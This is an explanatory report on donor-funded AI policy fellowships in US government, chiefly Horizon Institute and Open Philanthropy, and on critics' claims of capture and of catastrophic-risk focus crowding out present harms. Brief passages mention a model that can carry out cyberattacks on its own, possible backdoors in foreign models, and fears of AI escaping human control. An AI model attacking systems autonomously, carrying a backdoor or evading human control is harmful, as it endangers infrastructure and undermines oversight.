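# Building government technical capacity versus philanthropic capture of AI policy

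## How outside money puts technical experts into government

Private nonprofits, not the government, pay some of the people who work on AI policy in the US Congress and federal agencies. The nonprofits raise money from donors, choose and train candidates, and help them find a placement in a government office, usually for a year or two. Such fellowships are common in Washington, where scientific societies and health foundations also run them. The best-known AI programme is more controversial than most because it began with a donor whose main worry about AI is catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm.

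Supporters say the programmes build technical capacity, meaning a government's ability to understand, draft and enforce technical policy with people who answer to it. Critics say they are a form of capture, which means steering public policy away from the public interest and towards a particular group's aims. Both sides are talking about placed staff, who work in a government office (the host office) in jobs that an outside body pays for or arranges. Often they also mean think tanks and campaign groups, which work quite differently.

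### The donor

Coefficient Giving, a funder and adviser in San Francisco, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy served as the foundation's "outsourced staff", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*, so money from Open Philanthropy and money from Good Ventures mostly have the same source. In its press release on the name change, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Outside donors have recently added more than $300 million, but mostly for global health, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

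The organisation has close links with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare. Others are longtermists, who see protecting the long-run future as a moral priority and so worry about anything that might end human civilisation. AI and engineered pandemics worry them most, which is why the fellowships below cover biotechnology as well as AI.

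### The steps of a placement

Instead of hiring people itself, the donor makes a grant to an intermediary that picks them, in this case the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), a Washington nonprofit. Applicants for Horizon's 2027 cohort provide written answers and references, attend interviews and complete a short paid work test, according to its call for applications, which Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* passes on to students. They need some demonstrated knowledge of their technology but no policy experience, and they choose one of three tracks: executive branch, Congress or think tank.

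Training runs from January to March, part-time and mostly remote. Fellows learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in the field. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and those offices can turn them down. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and coaches fellows for interviews. Under the rules of Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which Horizon grew out of, fellows on the agency and think-tank tracks had to leave if they found no host within two months of training. Fellows rarely fail to find one. All 15 finalists in the first round found a place, and Horizon now gives its matching rate as nearly 100%.

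This step matters to the argument over capture because a donor cannot place someone in a senator's office unless the senator's staff want that person. But the intermediary chooses all the candidates, and a short-staffed office offered a free full-time expert has little reason to hold out for a different one.

The legal route depends on the branch of government. Agencies usually use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a nonprofit lend someone to a federal office and keep paying their salary. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described the Act as covering Capitol Hill too, though the House and Senate also have their own rules for fellows paid by outside organizations.

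During the placement, Horizon pays the fellow's salary and the host office directs the work. Open Philanthropy listed researching topics, briefing members, preparing hearings and drafting legislation among the likely tasks of a fellow in Congress. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and then executive director, said that Horizon did little more during this period than have an occasional conversation about careers. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, similarly told Politico that his fellow always worked under senior aides. In the early programme, Open Philanthropy did keep one form of influence after placement, since a second term required its agreement as well as that of the fellow and the host.

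The fellowships are meant to lead to permanent jobs. By Horizon's own count, over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time roles in policy and government, though this figure combines government offices and think tanks. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow. Fellows hired by their host offices stay in government after the outside salary ends, so a count of current fellows understates how many people have entered government this way.

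### Horizon's origin and programmes

Zwetsloot earned a doctorate in political science, worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. While hiring there, he kept meeting people who understood the technology well but had no policy experience, and he had few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy, already CSET's main funder, agreed to try out a fellowship. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit of his own at the time, so Open Philanthropy housed the project, and the first call for applicants went out under the funder's name in 2021.

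In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort, paid partly to the fellows and partly to some of their hosts. Fewer of the fellows went into government than the later controversy might suggest. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy introduced that summer, ten went to think tanks such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity. Horizon became a separate organisation the same year.

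It is debatable how independent the fellowship was from Open Philanthropy at the start. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the funder, told Politico that even in the incubation period it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", and Zwetsloot likewise says he ran the project independently. That may well be true of who read the applications, but the selection criteria included the funder's priorities. The launch announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, told candidates that the selectors would look for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". A gentler version from August 2022 referred to candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, and added that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By the time of Politico's report,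 Horizon's fellowship page had no such language, and Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen for belief in long-term AI risk. The call for 2027 has no such test either.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown quickly. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Its other supporters include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Horizon says it turns down donors who want particular policy outcomes. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and plans to train and place another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort yet, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026).

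Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator, which began in 2025 and gives part-time remote training, mentoring and grants of up to $100,000 to people trying to move into AI policy. Its intended participants include mid-career professionals who need money and contacts to cover a gap of three to twelve months, according to a La Follette School notice, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). By January 2026 the program had served more than 60 people and committed about $400,000 in grants. Participants have no host office yet, so they are not under the supervision that comes with a placement. Horizon also maintains a careers website and offers advice and headhunting.

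Horizon's newest program is the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which took applications until July 22, 2026. Horizon argued that the latest models had made the security implications of AI urgent and that the federal government lacked staff who understood them. The fellowship takes only US citizens, places them only in executive branch offices, and looks for people who can be useful on the first day, preferably with a security clearance. The pay, listed in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), is well above that of the regular fellowship.

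| Programme | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy fellowship, 2023 placements | $70,000 | $105,000 | none |
| Horizon Fellowship, 2027 cohort | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |
| AI Rapid Response Fellowship, 2026 | none | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | from $250,000 |

All three programmes add a stipend for health care or other benefits. In 2023 Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The new pay bands reflect that principle less clearly, and make more sense if the purpose is to get experienced people into agencies fast, whether or not they stay.

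### Older fellowships and a corporate one

The model predates Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in Congress and the executive branch, and TechCongress places technologists in Congress. TechCongress began with a crowdfunding campaign by its founder, Travis Moore, and had sent 39 fellows to Congress about five years later, according to its *Applications are open for the 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. Its fellows have worked on consequential projects, such as a House antitrust subcommittee's report on the largest technology companies, an example from TechCongress' *Applications are open for the 2021 Congressional Innovation Scholars Program*.

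When Open Philanthropy's organisers took questions from applicants in 2021, someone asked how their fellowship would differ from those run by AAAS and TechCongress. *AMA* says the experience would be much the same, except that Open Philanthropy's fellowship also placed people in think tanks and its organisers were especially keen on fellows who shared the funder's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies. Defenders who cite AAAS and TechCongress as precedents therefore have a stronger case about how the fellowship works than about how its first fellows were chosen.

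Companies can fund experts in government in the same way. The UK government has announced a 12-month fellowship that brings in AI experts using a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The fellows build tools for public services with open-source models such as Meta's Llama, so the grant pays people to use the kind of product that Meta sells, or at least promotes.

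### Three channels of influence

Politico's report covered staff placed in government, think-tank experts and a campaign group. Their money often comes from the same source, but they answer to different employers and use their expertise in different ways. Much of the later argument has treated them as one network.

Placed staff work inside the government office that hosts them. They see drafts, sit in on negotiations and may write legislative text, but they speak for that office, and an elected member or agency official decides what to do with their work. They have the closest access of the three groups and the least freedom to push their own views.

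Grant-funded think-tank advisers stay outside government and publish, brief and testify under their own names. They have received far more money than the early fellowships. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In the spring of 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity. Advisers can propose whatever policies they like. In April 2023, for example, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI systems that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. RAND told Politico that the grants had not influenced its recommendations.

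Funded advocates campaign in public for a position. The Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, organised the May 2023 open letter in which AI executives and researchers warned of a "risk of extinction from AI". Such a group's aims are clear from its public campaigning, although its funders may be less obvious.

The categories overlap. Horizon also pays fellows at RAND, CSET and other think tanks, so not every Horizon fellow is a congressional staffer, and the total number of fellows placed is a poor measure of how many worked on legislation. Evidence about one channel also doesn't apply to another. Alstott's plan shows that a think-tank expert lobbied for what was effectively licensing, but it isn't evidence of what the fellow in Heinrich's office did.

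### The public dispute

The argument became public in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Heinrich and the two other senators then leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Supporters answer that government lacks people who understand the technology and cannot hire them fast enough by itself. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, makes this case in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. AI ethics researchers such as Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, fear that attention to catastrophe will crowd out present harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog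 group, objects to the arrangement itself and thinks fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. In 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner complained that fellows had worked on export controls for advanced chips, a cause many effective altruists favour. It also counted more placements with Republican offices in Congress (nine) than with Democratic ones (six). Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive, and Zwetsloot said he would prefer government to have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it.

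## The case for placement: government lacks people who understand AI

Supporters and critics of placement agree that Washington has too few staff who understand AI. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that both groups largely attribute the growth of Open Philanthropy's network to this shortage. They disagree about whether private donors should make up for the shortage.

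The argument that donors should do so goes roughly like this:

1. Good AI policy depends on technical judgments that generalist staff can't make.
2. Government can't hire enough people who can make them, because it pays too little and hires too slowly.
3. Without such people, lawmakers depend for technical advice on the companies they are trying to regulate.
4. Until government has its own experts, it is better off borrowing some from a nonprofit than going without.

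The last step in the argument is that placement is second best. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped for a day when fellowships like his "are no longer necessary". He also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships were not a long-term solution by themselves, because government needs the capacity in-house and the programmes are too small to supply it. Conceding this makes the case easier to defend, but it also commits supporters to the view that placement should be temporary.

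### What the experts would do

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists some of the questions that officials now face. How capable must an open-weight model, which anyone can download, be before it poses an unacceptable biosecurity risk? Do foreign models contain backdoors that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure?

Test scores alone don't answer such questions. A model's score depends partly on its scaffolding, the tools and software that developers put around it, so testers have to experiment to find out what the model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or by brute force, and whether a failure came from the model or from a flawed question. An official who can't do this work, or at least follow it, has to take someone else's word for the result.

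IFP's main example of what goes wrong is the 2026 release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on its own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. The episode shows that the government was unprepared, but it is weaker evidence of a staffing problem, since even an agency full of experts would have needed someone to give it access.

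Republicans also argue that the government lacks AI expertise. Founders Pledge quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small team of analysts could have foreseen AI's growing demand for energy years ahead, if the government had had the staff and the mandate. People can also want more experts in government without wanting more regulation. Founders Pledge says that better technical knowledge would protect against both over-regulation and under-regulation, which seems right, at least if the experts themselves disagree about how much regulation is needed.

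### How large the shortage is

Supporters often cite the share of new AI PhDs who go into government, which Founders Pledge puts at less than 1%. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, which covers the United States and Canada, reports that 62.75% of 2024 graduates went to industry and 31.59% to academia, and that government's share has been below 5% in every year since 2010. The number of new AI PhDs rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, but all of the growth went to academia.

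These numbers show where AI scientists go, not how many of them government needs. Preparing a hearing or drafting a bill rarely takes a doctorate in machine learning. Horizon doesn't require one. In its latest call for applicants, which Binghamton University republished, it lists historians, lawyers and doctors among those it has helped into public service, and accepts "deep self-study" as a sign of expertise. Many of its fellows are therefore people who know enough about AI to be useful in a policy office. Policy offices may lack exactly such people, but the PhD figures don't measure how scarce they are.

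Congress used to have more technical help of its own. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972, wrote studies for committees of both parties until a new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third that year, and the staff never returned to its earlier size. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since built up a technology assessment team, but the Office of Technology Assessment has never reopened.

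Federal agencies have lost technologists more recently. In March 2025 the General Services Administration closed 18F, a team of engineers and designers who built digital services for other agencies. CISA also shrank in 2025. By September 2026 it was trying to rebuild and had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). Few of them are likely to be AI specialists, but the backlog illustrates the complaint about slow hiring, since CISA had already found people who wanted to work there.

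These losses count against the claim that government *can't* hire. Congress chose to close its technology office, and the Trump administration chose to cut its workforce. A donor who supplies experts to a government that has decided to do without them is partly undoing a decision by elected officials. Supporters can reply that no fellow arrives unless a host office wants one. That is a good defense when the host is a senator, who is also accountable to voters, but a weaker one when the host is an office deep inside an agency whose leaders have just cut that office's posts.

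### The government's own AI testers

The most direct evidence of a shortage concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

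CAISI received $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year and has about $15 million to spend, including its share of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that it needs $84 million a year to do all its work under the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a limited version of that work. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. The ratios probably differ because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million from Congress.

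IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so CAISI's appropriation would pay for about 28 of them, with nothing left for computing. Horizon planned to place more people than that in 2026 alone, and the $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023 was more than Congress gave CAISI for 2026. Supporters of placement will see how little the government spends on understanding AI, while critics will notice how little money a single donor needs to match it.

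Some of those who call CAISI underfunded have ties to the same donor, Coefficient Giving. It is Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses, and IFP's co-founder Caleb Watney is now Coefficient Giving's managing director of public policy. But many people without such ties agree. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration requested $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which is close to IFP's figure for the limited version. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. OpenAI has also asked for more money for CAISI, but its support is weak evidence because CAISI tests OpenAI's models.

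More experts would not solve CAISI's other problem, which is that nobody has to act on its findings. Transformer reports that many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Yet its tests appear to have had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information.

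According to the capacity argument, ignorance is the main obstacle to good policy. In this case, the government had already hired people with the relevant knowledge but made little use of it. Placed staff would probably have fared no better than permanent staff.

### Pay and the trouble with hiring

The highest salary on the federal government's general pay scale (GS-15, top step) was $195,200 in Washington in 2025. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers more than that to compete with industry. Special hiring authorities already allow higher pay, so the problem is partly the budget, not just the pay rules.

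Horizon's salaries suggest that pay explains only some of the shortage, since its fellows are willing to work in government for a salary the government could match. An ordinary fellow in the 2027 cohort will get $130,000, well within what a federal agency could offer an experienced person. Zwetsloot said that the lower 2023 salary was nowhere near what fellows could earn in the private sector, and people applied anyway.

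Zwetsloot's explanation is mostly cultural. AI engineers and government hiring managers come from different worlds and use different language, so people with a mutual interest never find each other. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that somebody once compared Horizon's work to a dating app. At CSET, hiring the technical people he met had felt risky, and it was often easier to hire a policy person and teach them the basics of AI. On this account, a placement makes it easier for an office to take that risk. Federal offices also look for technical people themselves. CAISI invites outside experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers, according to *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a page from its parent institute, NIST.

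Pay matters more for the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, whose senior fellows start at $250,000, about $55,000 above the top of the GS-15 scale. Horizon is offering a salary that an agency usually can't. But this also makes the promised handover harder, because when the outside salary ends, the agency must either use one of its special authorities or ask the fellow to take a large pay cut.

### Experts as a counterweight to lobbyists

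The third step in the argument is the most intuitive. AI companies know far more about their products than anyone in Congress, and they have plenty of lobbyists to explain them. This is partly why Zwetsloot wants permanent experts in government. He adds that society can't rely on companies alone to govern such important technologies.

According to IFP, the dependence arises because competition leads companies to keep secret much of what they know about their most advanced systems, while what is public circulates among specialists and seldom reaches the agencies. Briefings for policymakers are rare and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". A staffer with no technical background may therefore not notice what a company's presentation left out. Someone who has trained or tested models would at least know what to ask.

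This is plausible, but supporters mostly assert it. They don't point to a bill or a hearing in which a fellow caught a company's lobbyist making a misleading claim and the office changed course as a result.

Some of the experts also come from AI companies. In 2023 the Horizon AI fellow in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was then proposing to license advanced AI, had worked at OpenAI immediately before. Zwetsloot responded to worries about this revolving door by saying that former employees don't necessarily support their old employers, and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. No doubt some are, and working at an AI company gives people the recent inside knowledge that congressional offices lack most. But a programme that draws on the industry can't guarantee that its fellows are independent of it, so the office has to judge each fellow's independence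 for itself.

### What the placements have achieved

Horizon's matching rate of nearly 100% and retention rate of over 90% are slightly lower than in its early years. Founders Pledge reported 100% for both when Horizon had just passed 50 placements. A decline this small is not alarming, given that the programme has grown.

Almost all of these figures come from Horizon itself or from organisations that support it. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, though it did interview current and former fellows and other people in the policy world. They all spoke well of Horizon's ability to find good placements, but Founders Pledge said it was too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers with confidence.

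Even if the retention figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much capacity government has gained. It includes think-tank jobs, so someone can count as a success without ever having worked for the government. People who compete for a year of policy work in Washington are also likely to want a policy career already. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, but people tend to speak well of a programme that has just paid their salary. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would be more informative. If 60% of those applicants also ended up in policy, Horizon's 90% would be much less impressive than if only 10% did.

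Demand from host offices is easier to establish. Horizon says most fellows receive several offers. The offices get this labour free, so the offers don't show what they would pay for it, but a busy office still has to find each fellow a desk and a supervisor, and presumably wouldn't do that for someone it didn't expect to be useful.

The offices' own statements to Politico are less revealing. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that the committee had long benefited from fellowships, and that its AI fellow had worked mostly on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. Senator Heinrich's spokesperson said that the office gained from fellows' range of experience. A spokesperson for Senator Todd Young played down the role of his fellow, a biosecurity specialist, citing "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Blumenthal's office wouldn't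 say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Senator Mike Rounds's office didn't respond. These were press officers answering a reporter's questions about conflicts of interest, so they had good reason to stress that the senator was in charge and little reason to describe the fellow's work. The Commerce Committee's decision to hire its fellow full-time is better evidence than any of these statements, because the committee was spending its own money.

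When The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked for highlights of the first year, Zwetsloot's main example was a fellow who had helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free home COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. That sounds like useful public service, but it has nothing to do with AI. He expected many of the benefits to be "more nebulous and long-term", and to come from having enough people around who can answer policymakers' questions about technology. He may be right, but such benefits are hard for an outsider to check.

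### Whether free staff discourage permanent hiring

If placement is a stopgap, the most serious objection to it is that it might prolong the shortage. Congress rarely spends money on problems its members can tolerate, so a committee that gets a free AI fellow every year has less reason to pay for an expert of its own.

History gives the objection some support. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has been sending scientists to Congress since 1973, yet Congress still relies on fellowships and has since closed its own technology office. Horizon has also been growing recently and doesn't seem to be preparing to wind down. Founders Pledge tells donors that the work is "highly scalable". For 2027 Horizon has added senior fellows, who will typically lead workstreams and advise senior decision-makers. An agency would normally want a permanent official in that role.

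Supporters reasonably reply that the programmes are far too small to have this effect. A few dozen fellows a year, some of them in think tanks, can hardly explain why Congress underfunds its committees or CAISI. The 1995 cuts were part of a drive to shrink Congress's own budget, more than two decades before Horizon existed. Transformer reports that when members of the House Science Committee tried to authorise more money for CAISI in June 2026, a procedural rule capped the sum at $20 million. Nobody seems to have argued that CAISI could manage with fellows instead. IFP lists temporary staff on loan among the ways to help CAISI in the short run, but calls such measures piecemeal and says they wouldn't be enough even for the limited version. People who favour borrowing experts often also lobby for permanent budgets.

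This reply works for the federal budget as a whole but less well for a single office. Suppose a committee's staff director has money for one new post and can count on a free AI fellow each year. The director would sensibly hire someone for a subject that no donor will cover. That leaves AI to the donor, though no one in Congress decided that a donor should be responsible for it.

The Senate Commerce Committee did hire its fellow, but that is only one case. Assessing the objection requires comparing how many host offices pay for an AI expert themselves after the fellowship ends with how many ask for another fellow. Horizon's retention rate doesn't measure this, because it counts a fellow who moves to a job elsewhere in Washington as retained even if the old office is again left without an AI expert.

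## The charge from AI ethics researchers: catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

An AI expert on loan to a government office brings their own view of which AI problems matter most. This worries researchers who study present harms such as bias, surveillance and lost privacy. Few of them deny that government needs technical help, but they object that one donor has supplied much of it from a community preoccupied with catastrophic risk. They expect this to lead lawmakers to neglect other problems.

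### What the critics say

Deborah Raji spoke to Politico for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* just after attending the Senate's closed AI forum. She called the network's interest in speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and thought it would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the concern "speculative science fiction" and close to fearmongering.

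Raji mainly describes an effect, but Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, also alleges a motive. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she regards talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who are themselves investing heavily in AI companies. Google pushed her out after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, a linguist who also co-wrote that paper, calls "AI" a marketing term that helps companies dodge accountability "by making the machines sound like autonomous thinking entities" (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). On this view, warnings that AI might seize control also help companies market it.

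The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complains instead that the US government let itself be persuaded to regulate AI "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". But it doesn't think safety rules go too far, and it describes SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most advanced models, as a narrow measure that much of the industry fought anyway.

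The charge therefore combines four claims that could be true or false independently: that catastrophic risk is too speculative to guide policy, that the people Open Philanthropy funds think alike, that their focus on catastrophic risk takes legislative time away from other issues, and that the resulting rules, such as licensing, suit large firms.

### How speculative the risk is

In 2023, Venkatasubramanian asked, "What is the likelihood of these claims coming to pass?" A Nature editorial that year similarly called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* replies that if the harm would be large enough, even a low probability should get policymakers' attention. People treat nuclear accidents this way, and it seems right. Still, someone can tell a frightening story about almost any technology, so there has to be some evidence that the probability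 meets even a low threshold.

There is more such evidence now than in 2023. The Trump administration began by dismissing safety concerns, but by May 2026 it was arranging for CAISI to review models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using a new model to search for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. These developments and the alarm over Claude Mythos make it hard to call AI-enabled cyberattacks science fiction. They bear less directly on the fear that AI systems will escape human control, which Venkatasubramanian was mocking when he mentioned the Terminator. "Catastrophic risk" covers both, and critics who dismiss the whole category now have a weaker case than those who dismiss only the fear of losing control.

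Experts don't divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems tied at 21.6%. A government guided by this list would have to work on both present harms and catastrophic risks.

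### Whether the funded experts think alike

Venkatasubramanian thinks the network recruits for a worldview. He called effective altruism's presence at universities such as Stanford "a smart move", because students' views "get locked in place for a long time". He also compared the placements to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's Washington network, which he described as "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding".

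The 2021 call for applicants supports this charge for the first cohort, since it asked for alignment with the funder's longtermist priorities. Later cohorts are harder to judge. Remco Zwetsloot says Horizon's fellows hold a range of views on AI's existential dangers, but there seems to be no published survey of what they believe. Dropping the request for alignment from the application form wouldn't necessarily end the problem, because a fellowship that people hear about through effective altruist friends will attract effective altruists even without screening.

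Supporters point out that many of the funded people work on issues other than catastrophic AI risk. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the House Science Committee said its fellow's work advanced priorities including innovation and American competitiveness. CSET said that some of its researchers emphasise AI's existing harms, and Open Philanthropy said that many of its AI policy grantees don't particularly share its concern about catastrophe. The biosecurity fellows are a less convincing example. They may do little work on AI regulation, but engineered pandemics are the other major longtermist concern, so their work is weak evidence that funded people hold different views.

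The replies include no example of a fellow whom the programme placed to work on discrimination or workplace surveillance. There may well be some, but if there were many, Horizon would have had every reason to mention them when Politico called.

### The British summit and the renamed institute

The critics' most visible grievance was Britain's AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter of protest beforehand, coordinated by the campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, according to the organisers' announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

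The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that paid too much attention to remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harms were being "fired from your job by algorithm", being refused fair loan terms because of your postcode, and being subjected to biometric surveillance. They argued that dealing with such problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

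Computer Weekly reported Sunak's defence that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet, but would have "incredibly serious" consequences if it materialised. Swoboda and colleagues add that an international summit naturally takes up global dangers, much as climate summits deal with warming more than local air pollution. That is a fair defence of the topic, but it doesn't explain the guest list, which was at least half of the complaint. Unions and rights groups said that the government had shut out the people most affected by AI.

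A House of Lords committee later agreed with the critics in part. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned". The AI Security Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security", according to Fortune (2025). If Hogarth is right, the renaming took little away from work on bias,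 because the institute had never given it much priority. That would support the critics' view of the agenda, but it would also mean that bias did not suddenly lose priority in 2025.

The new agenda doesn't fit the contrast between future and present harms very well. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which AI already makes easier. The government kept the present harms that police and security services deal with and dropped those that concern fairness. It also described the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". These statements show no sign of a donor's influence. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI, so they may have shaped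 the institute's early priorities, but the decision to announce that bias was excluded looks more like ordinary politics.

### Does attention to catastrophe displace present harms?

Venkatasubramanian argues that catastrophic risk crowds out present harms because Congress has limited attention for AI. "There's a sense that we get one shot", he told Politico, after which lawmakers stop paying attention. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Analysts can do both, but Venkatasubramanian's claim was about legislators, who have less time and many other subjects to consider.

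Swoboda and colleagues tried to formalize the argument. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They find little evidence for any of these. On legislation, they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction might think useless.

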